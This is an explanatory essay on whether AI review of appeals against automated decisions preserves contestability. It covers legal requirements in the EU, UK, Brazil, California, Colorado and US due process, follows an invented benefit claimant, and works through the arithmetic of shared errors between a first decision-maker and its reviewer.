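# When AI Reviews Appeals Against AI Decisions: Is Contestability Preserved?

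## What an appeal is for and how AI came to review appeals

An appeal is a request to look again at a decision and change it if it is wrong. People appeal when a welfare agency stops a payment, a tax office assesses too much tax, a lender refuses credit or a social media company deletes an account. Automated systems now make or prepare many of these decisions, and organisations have begun to use AI for the appeals too. A model may sort the appeals, draft rulings or decide cases itself. An AI review might catch mistakes in the original decision, but it might also repeat them, particularly if a similar model works from the same records.

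Contestability is the practical ability of an affected person to challenge a decision, be heard on new grounds and have an error put right. A formal right of appeal is only part of it. Myers West surveyed 519 social media users about content moderation; 230 had appealed and another 245 had not. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) reports that many of those who appealed had problems such as missing instructions or no reply. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) reports that some of those who had not appealed did not know how, and others expected no answer.

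### One stopped benefit

Ms Hale, an invented claimant, works part-time and receives a benefit that ends once her monthly earnings pass 1,200 euros. In May her employer's payroll file shows 1,800 euros, because a clerk has booked two months' wages of 900 euros each under one date. An automated check compares the file with the limit and stops the benefit. This is the first decision, meaning the decision under challenge. Ms Hale appeals and attaches two payslips.

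The reviewer is whoever decides the appeal, which can be a person, a model, or a person working from a model's draft. Suppose the reviewer opens the payroll file, sees 1,800 euros and confirms the stop. The reviewer has read the file correctly, but the decision is still wrong for the same reason as before. Shared errors are mistakes that the first decision-maker and the reviewer both make on the same cases more often than they would by chance.

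A reviewer who reads the payslips, notices the dates and recalculates the earnings will restore the benefit. This is a fresh (or "de novo") review, which decides the case again from the evidence without deferring to the first decision. In a sign-off review, a model drafts the appeal decision and a person approves or changes it. If the draft upholds the decision to stop the benefit and the caseworker has forty more files to review, the caseworker may not read the payslips. Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's suggestion when their own judgement or the evidence should have led them to a different conclusion.

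One appeal is weak evidence of how good a reviewer is. Suppose 100 people appeal and 40 of the first decisions were wrong. A reviewer who reverses 30 of the 40 wrong decisions has a catch rate of 75%. If they also reverse 6 of the 60 correct decisions, their false-reversal rate is 10%. Their reversal rate, the share of all appeals that end in a changed decision, is 36%. A much worse reviewer could have the same reversal rate by reversing 18 wrong decisions and 18 correct ones, with a catch rate of 45% and a false-reversal rate of 30%. The reversal rate is the easiest of these figures to publish because calculating it doesn't require knowing which first decisions were wrong.

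### Four things an appeal can supply

Ms Hale mainly wants her money. Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues (2020), in *Contestable Black Boxes*, describe appeal as the democratic mechanism for correcting errors and allowing reparation. In *Challenging the Machine*, which draws on a workshop with US officials, technology companies and advocates, Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024) list several causes of error: bad training data, software that does not reflect the law, wrong or incomplete data about the individual, and people who misread a machine's recommendation. A probabilistic tool will also produce some errors even when everything works as designed.

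*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) distinguishes two ways a decision can be contestable. Suppose a lender wants to know whether an applicant will repay, which it cannot observe in advance. A model estimates the probability from recorded features such as income, and the decision depends on whether the estimate exceeds a threshold. If the recorded features or the estimate are wrong, and the decision therefore differs from the one her true features would warrant at that threshold, it is "epistemically contestable". Even if the features and the probability are both right, she may be refused when she would have repaid, and the refusal is then "normatively contestable".

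Freiesleben and his co-authors identify three kinds of evidence that should lead a decision-maker to reverse:

- equally well-supported models disagree about the person;
- a recorded feature is wrong, and correcting it would change the decision;
- the first decision neglected a further fact that overturns it.

Ms Hale's payslips show that a feature recorded about her is wrong. The same paper distinguishes contesting a decision from "recourse", which means accepting the decision as correct and advising the person how to get a different one. Telling Ms Hale to work fewer hours would be recourse, and it would not help her.

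An appeal can also give someone a hearing, which is a chance to present facts that the first decision lacked. Suppose the payroll file is accurate this time and Ms Hale did receive 1,800 euros in May, but 900 of it was back pay, which the benefit rules disregard. The automated check has no field for back pay. Rechecking the file would not reveal the mistake, so she has to be able to tell someone about the back pay. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine*, a shorter version of the workshop recommendations, gives the example of a disability benefit that depends on "medical necessity", a real legal test. The factors in the software should not be the only way to prove medical necessity, and the applicant must be able to put other relevant factors to the reviewer.

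An appeal should also produce reasons. A letter that deals with the payslips lets Ms Hale see whether anyone considered them, and gives her reasoning to challenge at the next stage. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, the legal scholar Abiri (2026) asks for letters that connect the facts to published factors and for a duty to answer substantial points. He relies on Tom Tyler's research on procedural justice, which found that people accept even unfavourable decisions more readily when they can understand the explanation and have a voice in the process. A technical account of how the algorithm reached its output is a poor substitute because, as Aler Tubella and colleagues point out, it does not establish whether the decision followed the relevant rules.

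The last function of an appeal is to provide feedback that helps correct the system. The clerk who misdated Ms Hale's wages has probably misdated her colleagues' wages too. Landau and colleagues want agencies to monitor the number and nature of challenges, because a high rate may point to a flaw that calls for redesign or even withdrawal. Sometimes it takes a lawsuit to get the system corrected. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) describes a US state whose algorithm assigned people too few hours of care. The state replaced it in 2019, after a federal court found a breach of due process and a second lawsuit invalidated the algorithm.

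A reviewer may supply some of the four and not others. Australia's "robodebt" scheme is the clearest case. For four years the government used an automated system to match welfare payments against tax returns and raise debts, and sent letters pressing people to prove they owed nothing. Lyons and colleagues recount that an administrative tribunal overturned debts on grounds that applied to the whole system, but that the government kept using it. Only after a class action did the government concede that the scheme was unlawful and agree to refunds. People who appealed could get a correction and a hearing, but the tribunal's rulings did nothing for the many who did not appeal. A language model could easily supply a different mix, such as a quick, well-written letter of reasons for a ruling that ignored the person's payslips.

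### How scholars define contestability

Scholars disagree about how much of this the word "contestability" covers. Lyons and colleagues analysed 65 submissions to a 2019 Australian government consultation on AI ethics and found no consensus. Some respondents treated contestability as an end in itself, others as a means to fairness, accountability or autonomy. Lyons and colleagues define it broadly as the ability to contest, appeal or challenge algorithmic decisions. It requires an explanation, a way for a person to choose to contest the decision, and a process for reviewing it.

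Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue as lawyers for an individual right modelled on due process. They sort contestation schemes along two axes, which *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) describes. The first runs from rules to standards. A rule fixes details beforehand, such as the notice and the deadlines for complaining and replying, while a standard grants a right to contest and leaves the procedure to later decision-makers. The second runs from procedure to substance. A scheme may provide only a process, or may also specify the grounds on which a challenge can succeed. Combining the two axes gives four archetypes. Ms Hale would be worst off under a procedural standard, which would give her a right to contest but set no deadline for the agency and no ground on which she must win.

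Almada (2019), in *Human intervention in automated decision-making*, argues for "contestability by design", which means building ways to challenge decisions into a system at every stage of its life. At a minimum, users and third parties must be able to obtain human intervention in a given decision, though Almada warns that this intervention may introduce its own biases. Lyons and colleagues note that he also suggested a trusted third party's algorithm could review decisions automatically.

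*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) uses a far narrower definition, in which contestability means giving people information on which they can base a demand that a decision be revoked. The paper contrasts this with an account by Alfrink and colleagues, which requires the possibility of human intervention. A fully automated review poses no problem under the narrow definition, because that definition does not cover the review. Under Alfrink's, an appeal process with no human in it fails however accurate it is. If contestability is instead defined as a practical ability to be heard and have errors corrected, whether AI review preserves it depends on how reviewers perform.

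### From clerical recheck to fresh review

Ways of handling an appeal range roughly from making no new decision to having a person decide the whole case again. Three uses of AI fall in between, ordered by how much of the work the model does.

| Form of handling | What happens to Ms Hale's appeal |
|---|---|
| Clerical recheck | A clerk or program compares the same payroll file with the same limit |
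| Model triage | A model sorts the appeals and so affects which ones a person examines, and how soon |
| Model draft with human sign-off | A model proposes a ruling, and a caseworker approves or changes it |
| Fully automated decision | A model issues the ruling and no person takes part |
| Fresh human review | A person decides from all the evidence, without deferring to the first decision |

An appeal that the model marks as hopeless at triage may get two minutes of a person's time, even though triage looks the most harmless of the three. Sign-off ranges from a caseworker working through the evidence before opening the draft to one clicking "approve". AEPD's *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, guidance from the Spanish data protection authority, recommends judging a person's part in a decision by factors such as authority, competence, capacity, diligence and independence.

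A review's place on this scale does not determine how good it is. A model with access to the payslips could in principle decide the case afresh, while a tired official may do only a clerical recheck. Calls for "human review" often leave open what the reviewer should do. Lyons and colleagues ask whether the human would re-examine the input data, check how the algorithm worked, or decide the whole case again, and whether the reviewer may rely on the information that the algorithm used.

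Reviews also differ in who conducts them. The body that made the decision conducts an internal review, while a separate body, such as a tribunal, ombudsman or court, conducts an external one. Internal review is usually more practical, since the agency that stopped the benefit can also restart it. Courts are independent but slow and expensive. Abiri would have private companies offer both, with a structurally separate appeal unit inside the company and an outside body for escalation. He adds that outside reviewers need guaranteed access to the record. An external reviewer can still repeat the original error, as a tribunal would in Ms Hale's case if it saw only the payroll file.

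### How AI came to review appeals

In 2020 Aler Tubella and colleagues proposed checking contested decisions automatically. An organisation would translate the relevant law into precise, machine-readable rules, and when someone contested a decision, software would check whether the system had followed them. Their example was Lufthansa's pricing algorithm, which raised fares by up to 30% after a competitor went bankrupt. One rule might be that cheaper seats must sell out before more expensive ones go on sale. The researchers expected the method to work best where the regulation is clear and depends little on the outside world. Ms Hale's case illustrates this limit, because the benefit system applied the right rule to a false figure. A check on rule-following would clear the system unless the rules also covered the accuracy of the payroll file.

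Lyons and colleagues wrote in 2021 that if AI can make decisions, it can possibly also review or remake them, but only a couple of the submissions they read had considered this. They also asked how human reviewers would keep up with demand once automated systems were making decisions at scale.

Nevada brought AI into its unemployment appeals because of that volume. Four years after the pandemic, the state's employment agency still had more than 10,000 appeals outstanding, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada agencies eye artificial intelligence to speed jobless claims, DMV queries*. The agency had too few referees to hear them, so it turned to a Google tool that recommends a decision for a referee to verify (Route Fifty, *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals*, 2025). Meta has gone further. *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reports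 that people whose accounts Meta's AI has wrongly deleted can often appeal only to more AI.

The two examples differ in who made the first decision as well as in who reviews it.

| | A person reviews | AI reviews |
|---|---|---|
| **A person made the first decision** | A doctor's decision about care, taken to a health ombudsman | Nevada unemployment appeals: AI draft, referee's sign-off |
| **AI made the first decision** | Robodebt notices, taken to a tribunal | Meta account bans, where the appeal often goes to more AI |

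Two of these placements are approximate. Robodebt used automated data matching, which is much simpler than a modern AI model. In Nevada, the referee still makes the final decision, and the example is in the upper row because the reports describe AI only at the appeal stage.

Shared errors are the greatest worry in the lower right-hand cell, where AI reviews AI decisions, since one company may use the same model, or closely related ones, for both. An AI reviewer of human decisions doesn't share another model's blind spots, though it can still repeat the first decision-maker's error if both rely on the same faulty record. Evidence from Nevada therefore applies only partly to Meta. In most public examples, including Nevada and robodebt, AI is used for either the original decision or the review, but not both.

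## What the law demands of the reviewer

Legislators wrote most of the relevant laws with automated first decisions in mind, and few considered that a model might also decide the appeal. A single word, such as "solely" or "meaningful", often determines whether this is allowed, and the answer varies between jurisdictions.

| Law | May a model decide the appeal alone? | What must a person do? |
|---|---|---|
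| EU data protection law, Article 22 | Unsettled, but probably not once the affected person asks for a human | "Intervene", which the article does not define |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 20(6) | No | Supervise, and be suitably qualified |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Not once the affected person asks for a human | Intervene |
| Brazil's data protection law, Article 20 | Yes | Nothing |
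| California's privacy regulations | No, if the business offers an appeal instead of an opt-out | Analyse the output and other relevant information, with power to change the decision |
| Colorado's AI Act, 2024 text | Only if human review is not technically feasible | Review, which the act does not define |

### Human intervention under the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. If the organisation relies on contract or consent, Article 22(3) gives the person at least the right to obtain human intervention, to express their point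 of view and to contest the decision.

Ms Hale may not be able to rely on that list. An agency that stops benefits automatically usually acts under a national statute, and Article 22 then leaves it to that statute to set "suitable measures" to protect her. A borrower refused by a bank's algorithm therefore has a stronger claim to human intervention under EU law than a welfare claimant does.

Article 22 can also apply when AI decides only the appeal. Suppose a caseworker stopped the benefit and a model alone rejected the appeal. The caseworker's decision falls outside the article, but the rejection is itself a decision with legal effects, and no person made it. On that reading, the agency would need a legal ground for using the AI reviewer.

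Article 22(3) does not specify how a contested decision should be made again. *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) sets out four possibilities. In two of them, the person loses the Article 22(3) safeguards against the new decision.

| Way of contesting | Who makes the new decision | Safeguards against the new decision |
|---|---|---|
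| New human decision | A person, without the algorithm's help | Lost |
| Human decision informed by the algorithm | A person who considers the algorithm's assessment, the objections, or both | Lost |
| Human check, new automated decision | The algorithm, while a person monitors the data and the processing | Kept |
| New automated decision | The algorithm alone | Kept |

The safeguards disappear because they protect people only against solely automated decisions. Oddly, a borrower can use Article 22 to contest a second refusal from the algorithm, but not a hurried refusal from a bank employee. Other routes, such as a court or an ombudsman, may remain open in both cases.

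An organisation may use a fully automated review only if people can invoke the three rights in Article 22(3) separately. In that case, someone who contests a decision without asking for human intervention could receive another automated ruling. If the rights form a unit, a person must take part whenever someone contests a decision. Wachter and colleagues think it may be more sensible to read the rights as separate, since a person may want to explain their situation without starting a costly challenge. The European Parliament had proposed an explicit right to "human assessment", but the final text omitted it. Even if the rights are separate, the borrower can still ask for a human, so the review can be fully automated only when the borrower does not ask.

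An organisation might try to escape Article 22 by having an employee pass on the algorithm's answer. Wachter and colleagues note that the limits of "solely automated" are unclear here, though European data protection authorities warn in their guidance against fabricating human involvement to get around the rule.

### Two rulings from the EU Court of Justice

In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), decided in December 2023, the EU Court of Justice made it harder to avoid the rules on automated decisions by leaving the final step to someone else. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated a score for how likely a loan applicant was to repay, and a lender refused the loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the lender had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could be left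 without an explanation of the score, because the lender could not give one and the agency would have no duty to.

The *SCHUFA* ruling could extend by analogy to sign-off review, because a caseworker who approves nearly every draft ruling also draws strongly on a model's output. The draft could then count as an automated decision, and the person affected would keep the safeguards that calling it a "human decision informed by the algorithm" appears to remove. The analogy is imperfect because *SCHUFA* concerned a score from a separate company, and the court did not say how much reliance is too much. A claimant making this argument would need evidence of how caseworkers treat the drafts, such as how often they change them.

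*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, concerned what people can find out before they contest a decision. A mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract costing about 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the customer's data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or court, which then weighs the competing interests.

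The court suggested that a company could explain to what extent different personal data would have changed the result. This is close to the "counterfactual explanation" that Wachter and colleagues proposed in 2017. In their example, a bank tells an applicant that it refused her a loan because her income was £30,000, and that it would have offered the loan if her income had been £45,000. In a similar letter, the agency would tell Ms Hale that it had counted 1,800 euros for May and that she would have kept her benefit if it had counted 1,200, so she would know which figure to dispute.

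Wachter and colleagues found no binding right to an explanation in the GDPR and no explicit link between the rights to information and the right to contest. In its 2025 ruling, the court supplied that link by stating that the main purpose of the information is to let people use their rights under Article 22(3). An explanation helps less, however, when a person decides the case again and disregards the algorithm, because the algorithm's reasons then have little effect on the outcome.

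### Changes proposed in the digital omnibus

The 2016 wording of Article 22 is still in force in December 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing it as part of the "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to EU data laws. Member states agreed on a negotiating position in October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Negotiations on a final text can start once the European Parliament also has a position (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, 2026). Rudl reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) that Parliament should have one in February. The Council gave final approval in June to the separate AI omnibus, which amends the EU's AI Act (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026).

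The Commission wanted to replace the Article 22 right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with a statement of when organisations may make them, but member states resisted. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), the digital rights group EDRi welcomed an early draft because it appeared to drop the changes to the article's structure. A later draft from May, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), does amend the article but keeps it as a right, along with human intervention, the chance to express a view and the right to contest the decision.

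The May draft would still make automated first decisions easier to justify. A company could treat an automated decision as "necessary" for a contract even if an employee could have made it. If that wording became law, companies could automate more refusals while owing people the same rights afterwards, and whoever handles appeals would receive more cases.

### Supervised review on online platforms

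Online platforms face a more specific rule in Article 20 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online intermediaries, which has applied in full since February 2024. According to the text in Prighter's *Internal complaint-handling system*, a platform must give users at least six months to complain, free of charge, if it removes their post, suspends their account or stops them from earning money from their content. People who reported someone else's post can also complain if the platform left it up. The platform must handle complaints diligently and not arbitrarily, give reasons, and reverse its decision if the complaint contains sufficient grounds.

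Article 20(6) requires suitably qualified staff to supervise decisions on complaints and bars platforms from reaching those decisions "solely" by automated means. The rule applies whether a moderator or a model took down the post, so it covers AI review of both human and AI decisions.

How much work the staff must do is less clear. Suppose a platform receives a million complaints, a model decides them all, and employees check a random 1%. No person has seen the other 990,000 complaints, so those decisions seem to be "solely" automated, although the platform could argue that qualified staff supervise the process. Recital 58 of the DSA, in its explanatory preamble, supports a stricter reading because it calls for human review where a platform uses automated means. A platform is in a stronger legal position if an employee approves each of the model's draft decisions after a few seconds, though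 the user may be no better off.

Article 20 also does not require the reviewer to be separate from whoever made the first decision. A platform could use the same model to remove posts and draft appeal rulings. The duties to act diligently and non-arbitrarily might limit that practice if the model kept repeating its mistakes. The European Commission has relied on Article 20 in proceedings over Meta's appeal system.

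A user may also have rights under both laws. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, says in its draft *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2025) that complaining under the DSA does not affect a person's rights under the GDPR. Someone who lost an account to an automated ban could therefore complain to the platform and, if the ban affected them seriously enough, also demand human intervention under Article 22 of the GDPR.

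### The United Kingdom, Brazil, California and Colorado

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since rewritten Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose provisions on automated decisions have been in force since February 2026. The act generally lets organisations automate significant decisions, with safeguards. They must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The act treats a decision as solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement", so the safeguards still apply when a person merely signs it off. Ministers can specify by regulation what counts as meaningful, so they could make the standard stricter or looser without a new act.

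Brazil, by contrast, dropped its requirement for human review. Article 20 of its 2018 data protection law originally gave people a right to have a natural person review decisions based solely on automated processing, but a provisional measure removed the words "by a natural person" that December. Congress tried to restore human review in 2019, but President Bolsonaro vetoed the clause, arguing that it would harm companies' business models, particularly those of start-ups. People in Brazil can still request a review, but a company may use the same model or a different one to conduct it.

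California's privacy regulations describe the human reviewer's job in the most detail. They apply to businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions about matters such as loans, housing, jobs and healthcare. Businesses that already use it must comply by 1 January 2027. A consumer can generally opt out, but a business need not allow this if it offers an appeal to a human reviewer. For this exception to apply, the reviewer must know how to interpret the system's output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision. The consumer must also be able to submit information to support the appeal.

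If Ms Hale's dispute were with a lender rather than a welfare agency, her payslips would count as relevant information under these rules. An employee who only confirmed that the algorithm had run correctly would not meet the standard. California's rule requires a competent reviewer with authority over the decision, but it doesn't require the reviewer to form a view before seeing the algorithm's output.

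Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, gives people a chance to appeal adverse decisions in areas such as employment, lending and housing. The appeal must allow human review "if technically feasible", unless an appeal would be against the person's interests, for example because delay could endanger their life. The feasibility condition is strange because human review is rarely technically impossible, though a company may lack the money or staff for it. In August 2025 the legislature postponed the act's start to 30 June 2026 to allow time for revision. The 2024 wording is therefore better evidence of what legislators first intended than of what binds a Colorado lender now.

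### Due process in the United States

The US Constitution bars government agencies from taking a person's "life, liberty, or property" without due process. This could limit an AI reviewer in a state unemployment office, but not one at a private company such as Meta.

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), a case about New York welfare recipients, the Supreme Court ruled that officials must hold a hearing before they stop a person's payments. Recipients must receive notice with reasons, and they must be able to present evidence orally and confront adverse witnesses. The decision-maker must be impartial and must not have taken part in the decision under review. He or she must rely only on the law and the evidence at the hearing, and must explain the result.

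The last condition would be hard to apply if an agency used AI for both the original decision and the appeal. An official who stopped Ms Hale's benefit could not hear her appeal. If a model recommended stopping it, a court would have to decide whether a second copy of that model had "taken part", and perhaps whether a newer version from the same developer had. Human officials are separate people even when they share training and habits, so the 1970 rule offers little guidance on this.

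*Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) replaced *Goldberg*'s firm requirements with a balancing test for most cases. George Eldridge had lost his disability benefits after officials reviewed written reports, and he argued that he should have had a hearing first. The Supreme Court disagreed. It weighed three factors:

- the private interest at stake;
- the risk that the existing procedure will produce a wrong decision, and the probable value of an extra or different safeguard;
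- the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of the safeguard.

Suppose a US agency replaced its human appeal referees with a model, and someone in Ms Hale's position demanded a human referee. Her interest is strong, because she may need the benefit for rent and food. The government's interest in avoiding cost and backlogs favours the model. The dispute would then depend on the middle factor. The agency would need to know how many wrong decisions the model catches and how many more a person would catch, which it could not learn from a reversal rate.

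The court in *Mathews* treated reversal rates as relevant but not decisive. The rate ranged from 3.3% to 58.6%, depending on which decisions the parties counted. The court was also cautious because claimants could submit new evidence on appeal, so a reversal might reflect that evidence rather than a mistake by the first official.

Two other parts of the judgment would affect an AI reviewer. The court distinguished disability decisions, which it thought relied mostly on routine medical reports, from welfare decisions, in which a claimant's credibility often mattered. An agency could therefore more easily defend a model that compares payslip dates than one that decides whether a claimant is telling the truth. The court also judged procedures by how they perform in the general run of cases rather than in rare exceptions. That standard favors a reviewer with good average accuracy, but it does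 less for a claimant with an unusual case, such as one involving back pay that the system has no field for.

### The case for AI review

Delay can do as much damage as a wrong ruling. In the earlier example of 100 appeals, 40 people had wrongly lost their benefits. If human reviewers catch 30 of these errors but take six months, the 40 people miss 300 monthly payments over one year: six each for the 30 who win their appeals and twelve each for the ten who don't. If an AI reviewer catches only 20 errors but rules the same day, they miss 240 payments, twelve each for the 20 who lose their appeals. The AI reviewer therefore does less harm to these claimants, even though it is less accurate.

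An agency could do better by combining AI and human review. If the AI decides first, and a person then catches ten of the 20 remaining errors within six months, the loss falls to 180 monthly payments. The calculation leaves out money paid to people whose benefits the agency had rightly stopped, and including it would make a model with a high false-reversal rate look worse. It also assumes that people the AI turns down will appeal again and that the human reviewer won't defer to the AI. Still, it shows why a right to human review need not require a human to decide every appeal first.

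The cost of reviewing appeals affects how easy it is to make one. If each appeal takes an hour of a trained official's time, the agency has a reason to set short deadlines, demand forms or discourage weak claims. A model can read a long file for little money, so an agency could afford to accept appeals by phone, in many languages and without a fee. Whether it does this or just cuts staff is a policy choice.

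Human reviewers can be very inconsistent. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) found that Colombian asylum applicants in Miami's immigration court had a 5% chance of success before one judge and 88% before another. A single model applying one set of instructions should vary less, although small changes in wording can still alter its answers. This consistency is valuable only if the model applies the right rule. Ten caseworkers may disagree about Ms Hale's payslips, and one of them may notice the dates, whereas a model that ignores dates will miss the problem every time. But once someone discovers the model's mistake, the agency can correct it for everyone and search old cases for the same pattern.

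### A human decision or a well-calibrated one

Defenders of a right to a human decision argue that people are owed more than accuracy. One argument is that dignity requires letting a person who may lose their income explain themselves to someone who can understand what that loss means. Another is that an official can be held responsible for a ruling, by being asked to justify it and facing consequences for it, while a model cannot be blamed in the same way. Human reviewers can also notice when a rule gives an absurd result in a case its drafters never imagined, and can use whatever discretion the law allows.

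In *A Right to a Human Decision*, the legal scholar Aziz Huq (2020) considers arguments for a general right to have a person decide, based on accuracy, people's interest in participating and receiving reasons, the need for individual treatment, and harm to others. He finds that none of them justifies such a right. Human officials make mistakes, rely on generalisations and give reasons that may not reflect how they reached their decisions. Huq instead proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision", enforceable in court, which he considers a better way to address problems of due process, privacy and discrimination.

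Huq's reply is strong when the human review is only a formality. If a caseworker approves the model's draft without opening the payslips, Ms Hale gets neither understanding nor discretion, and the experiments on sign-off suggest this is a realistic worry. The responsibility argument also does not require a person to decide every case, because a named official could answer for the system's error rate, much as a hospital director answers for treatments that other people give.

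However, calibration is a weaker safeguard for appeals than for first decisions. A system is calibrated if its stated probabilities match the outcomes, so that 95% of the decisions it rates 95% likely to be correct are correct. Suppose an agency stops benefits for 1,000 people, and its system rates each decision 95% likely to be correct. If 50 of the decisions turn out to be wrong, the system is perfectly calibrated, but appeals exist to identify the 50 people who lost money they were entitled to.

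People who appeal also differ from people who don't. Suppose 50 of 1,000 claimants were wrongly treated. If 40 of them appeal, along with 60 of the other 950, then 40% of the appeals concern wrong decisions. A reviewer that starts from a 5% chance of error is calibrated for the whole caseload but greatly underestimates the chance of error in the appeals. Huq's standard can deal with this only if the agency measures calibration on appealed cases and the reviewer considers the new evidence each person submits. The right would then look much more like a right to a fresh review than a general guarantee about the machine.

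For disputes over records and arithmetic, a model that meets this stricter standard could serve claimants better than a slow or inattentive official. The argument for a human reviewer is stronger when the outcome depends on credibility or discretion, or when nobody has measured the model on appealed cases. The laws in force mostly don't make this distinction. Apart from California's detailed description of the reviewer's task, they regulate whether a person takes part and mostly don't specify how well the review must find mistakes.

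## When a second review adds anything: the arithmetic of shared errors

The number of mistakes found on appeal depends on how often the reviewer errs and whether the reviewer and the first decision-maker err on the same cases. Much of the mathematics comes from 1980s research on aircraft and reactor software, where engineers wanted to know whether a backup program would fail at the same time as the main one.

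### Accuracy does not fix the catch rate

For a decision that someone has appealed, let W mean that the first decision was wrong and R that the reviewer reverses it. The three rates from Ms Hale's example are then probabilities, in which the vertical bar means "given that":

- the catch rate is c = P(R | W);
- the false-reversal rate is f = P(R | not W);
- the reversal rate is P(R) = wc + (1 − w)f, where w is the share of appealed decisions that were wrong.

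Suppose a first decision-maker and a reviewer each judge the same 1,000 cases, with two possible answers per case, and each gets 100 wrong. The reviewer catches all of the first decision-maker's errors if the two sets of 100 don't overlap, and none if they are the same, but is 90% accurate either way. If the errors are independent, the reviewer also gets 10% of the first decision-maker's 100 errors wrong and catches the other 90%. For error rates e and r, *Who Should Verify?* (Bui and Mai, 2026) gives max(0, e + r − 1) and min(e, r) as the lower and upper limits on the share of cases that both get wrong.

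Bui and Mai also compared two language models that had each answered 803 of the same 1,000 multiple-choice questions correctly. Both then reviewed a third model's answers, 786 of which were right. Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 corrected 98 errors but made 122 correct answers wrong, leaving 762 right, fewer than it had answered correctly alone. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini corrected 93 errors and made only 66 correct answers wrong, leaving 813 right. An agency could not have predicted this difference from the two models' stand-alone test scores, which were the same.

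### The Eckhardt–Lee result

A wrongly stopped benefit stays stopped only if the agency and the reviewer both get the case wrong. Similarly, a reactor with two safety programs, either of which can shut it down, keeps running when it shouldn't only if both programs fail. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked out how often two such programs should fail together, and their argument also applies to reviewers.

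Let θ(x), the difficulty of case x, be the probability that a reviewer drawn at random from a population of similar reviewers gets the case wrong. Two reviewers from that population work without any contact. On any particular case their errors are independent, so the chance that both get it wrong is θ(x)². Averaging over all cases gives E[θ²], where E means the average, and the definition of variance turns this into

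P(both wrong) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The squared mean is what someone would predict by multiplying the two error rates. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every case is equally difficult. If difficulty varies at all, two reviewers who have never met will therefore fail together more often than the multiplication suggests. Dividing by E[θ] gives the share of the first reviewer's errors that the second one misses:

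P(second wrong | first wrong) = E[θ] + Var(θ) / E[θ].

A first mistake is evidence that the case is hard, which makes a second mistake more likely. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins that each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If the conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails 26% of the time rather than 25%.

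The gap can be much larger. All three groups of 1,000 cases below have a mean error of 10%.

| How difficulty varies | Cases both get wrong | Share of first errors missed |
|---|---|---|
| Every case has a 10% chance of error | 10 | 10% |
| Half the cases have a 2% chance, half 18% | 16.4 | 16% |
| 5% of cases always fail, the rest have about a 5.3% chance | 52.6 | 53% |

If half the cases have an 18% chance of error and the other half have a 2% chance, 90 of the first reviewer's 100 errors come from the harder half. The second reviewer misses 18% of those 90 and 2% of the other ten, about 16 in all. If 5% of cases always fail, those cases account for 50 of the 100 errors. The second reviewer misses all 50, plus two or three of the other 50.

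Ms Hale's case is like the cases that always fail, because nobody who relies on the payroll file can get it right. Further stages of appeal wouldn't help much either. A third reviewer of the same kind would still leave about 50 of the 100 errors uncorrected, compared with about three if half the cases had a 2% chance of error and the other half had an 18% chance.

Making a system more accurate can lower the catch rate. Suppose developers halve the error on ordinary cases from 5.3% to 2.6% but do nothing about the 5% of cases that the system always gets wrong. The mean error falls from 10% to 7.5%, while the share of first errors that a similar reviewer misses rises from 53% to 68%. This is still an improvement because fewer people receive a wrong decision, but those who do are less likely to have it corrected on appeal. The number of people left with an uncaught error falls only from about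 53 to 51 in every 1,000.

The result holds on average across a population of reviewers, so a particular pair may do better or worse. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, point out that it is usually impossible to estimate θ for a given case, because that would take many independent attempts at it. They conclude that engineers have to measure how often two programs fail together rather than assume it. The result also requires two separate draws from the population. An agency that runs one deterministic model twice on an unchanged file has made only one draw, so the second run will repeat every error of the first.

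### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

The best-known test of independence is Knight and Leveson's 1986 study, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. In it, 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, each wrote the same program without discussing it. The program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 test cases. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million more and counted a failure whenever any of a version's 241 outputs differed from a trusted reference program's.

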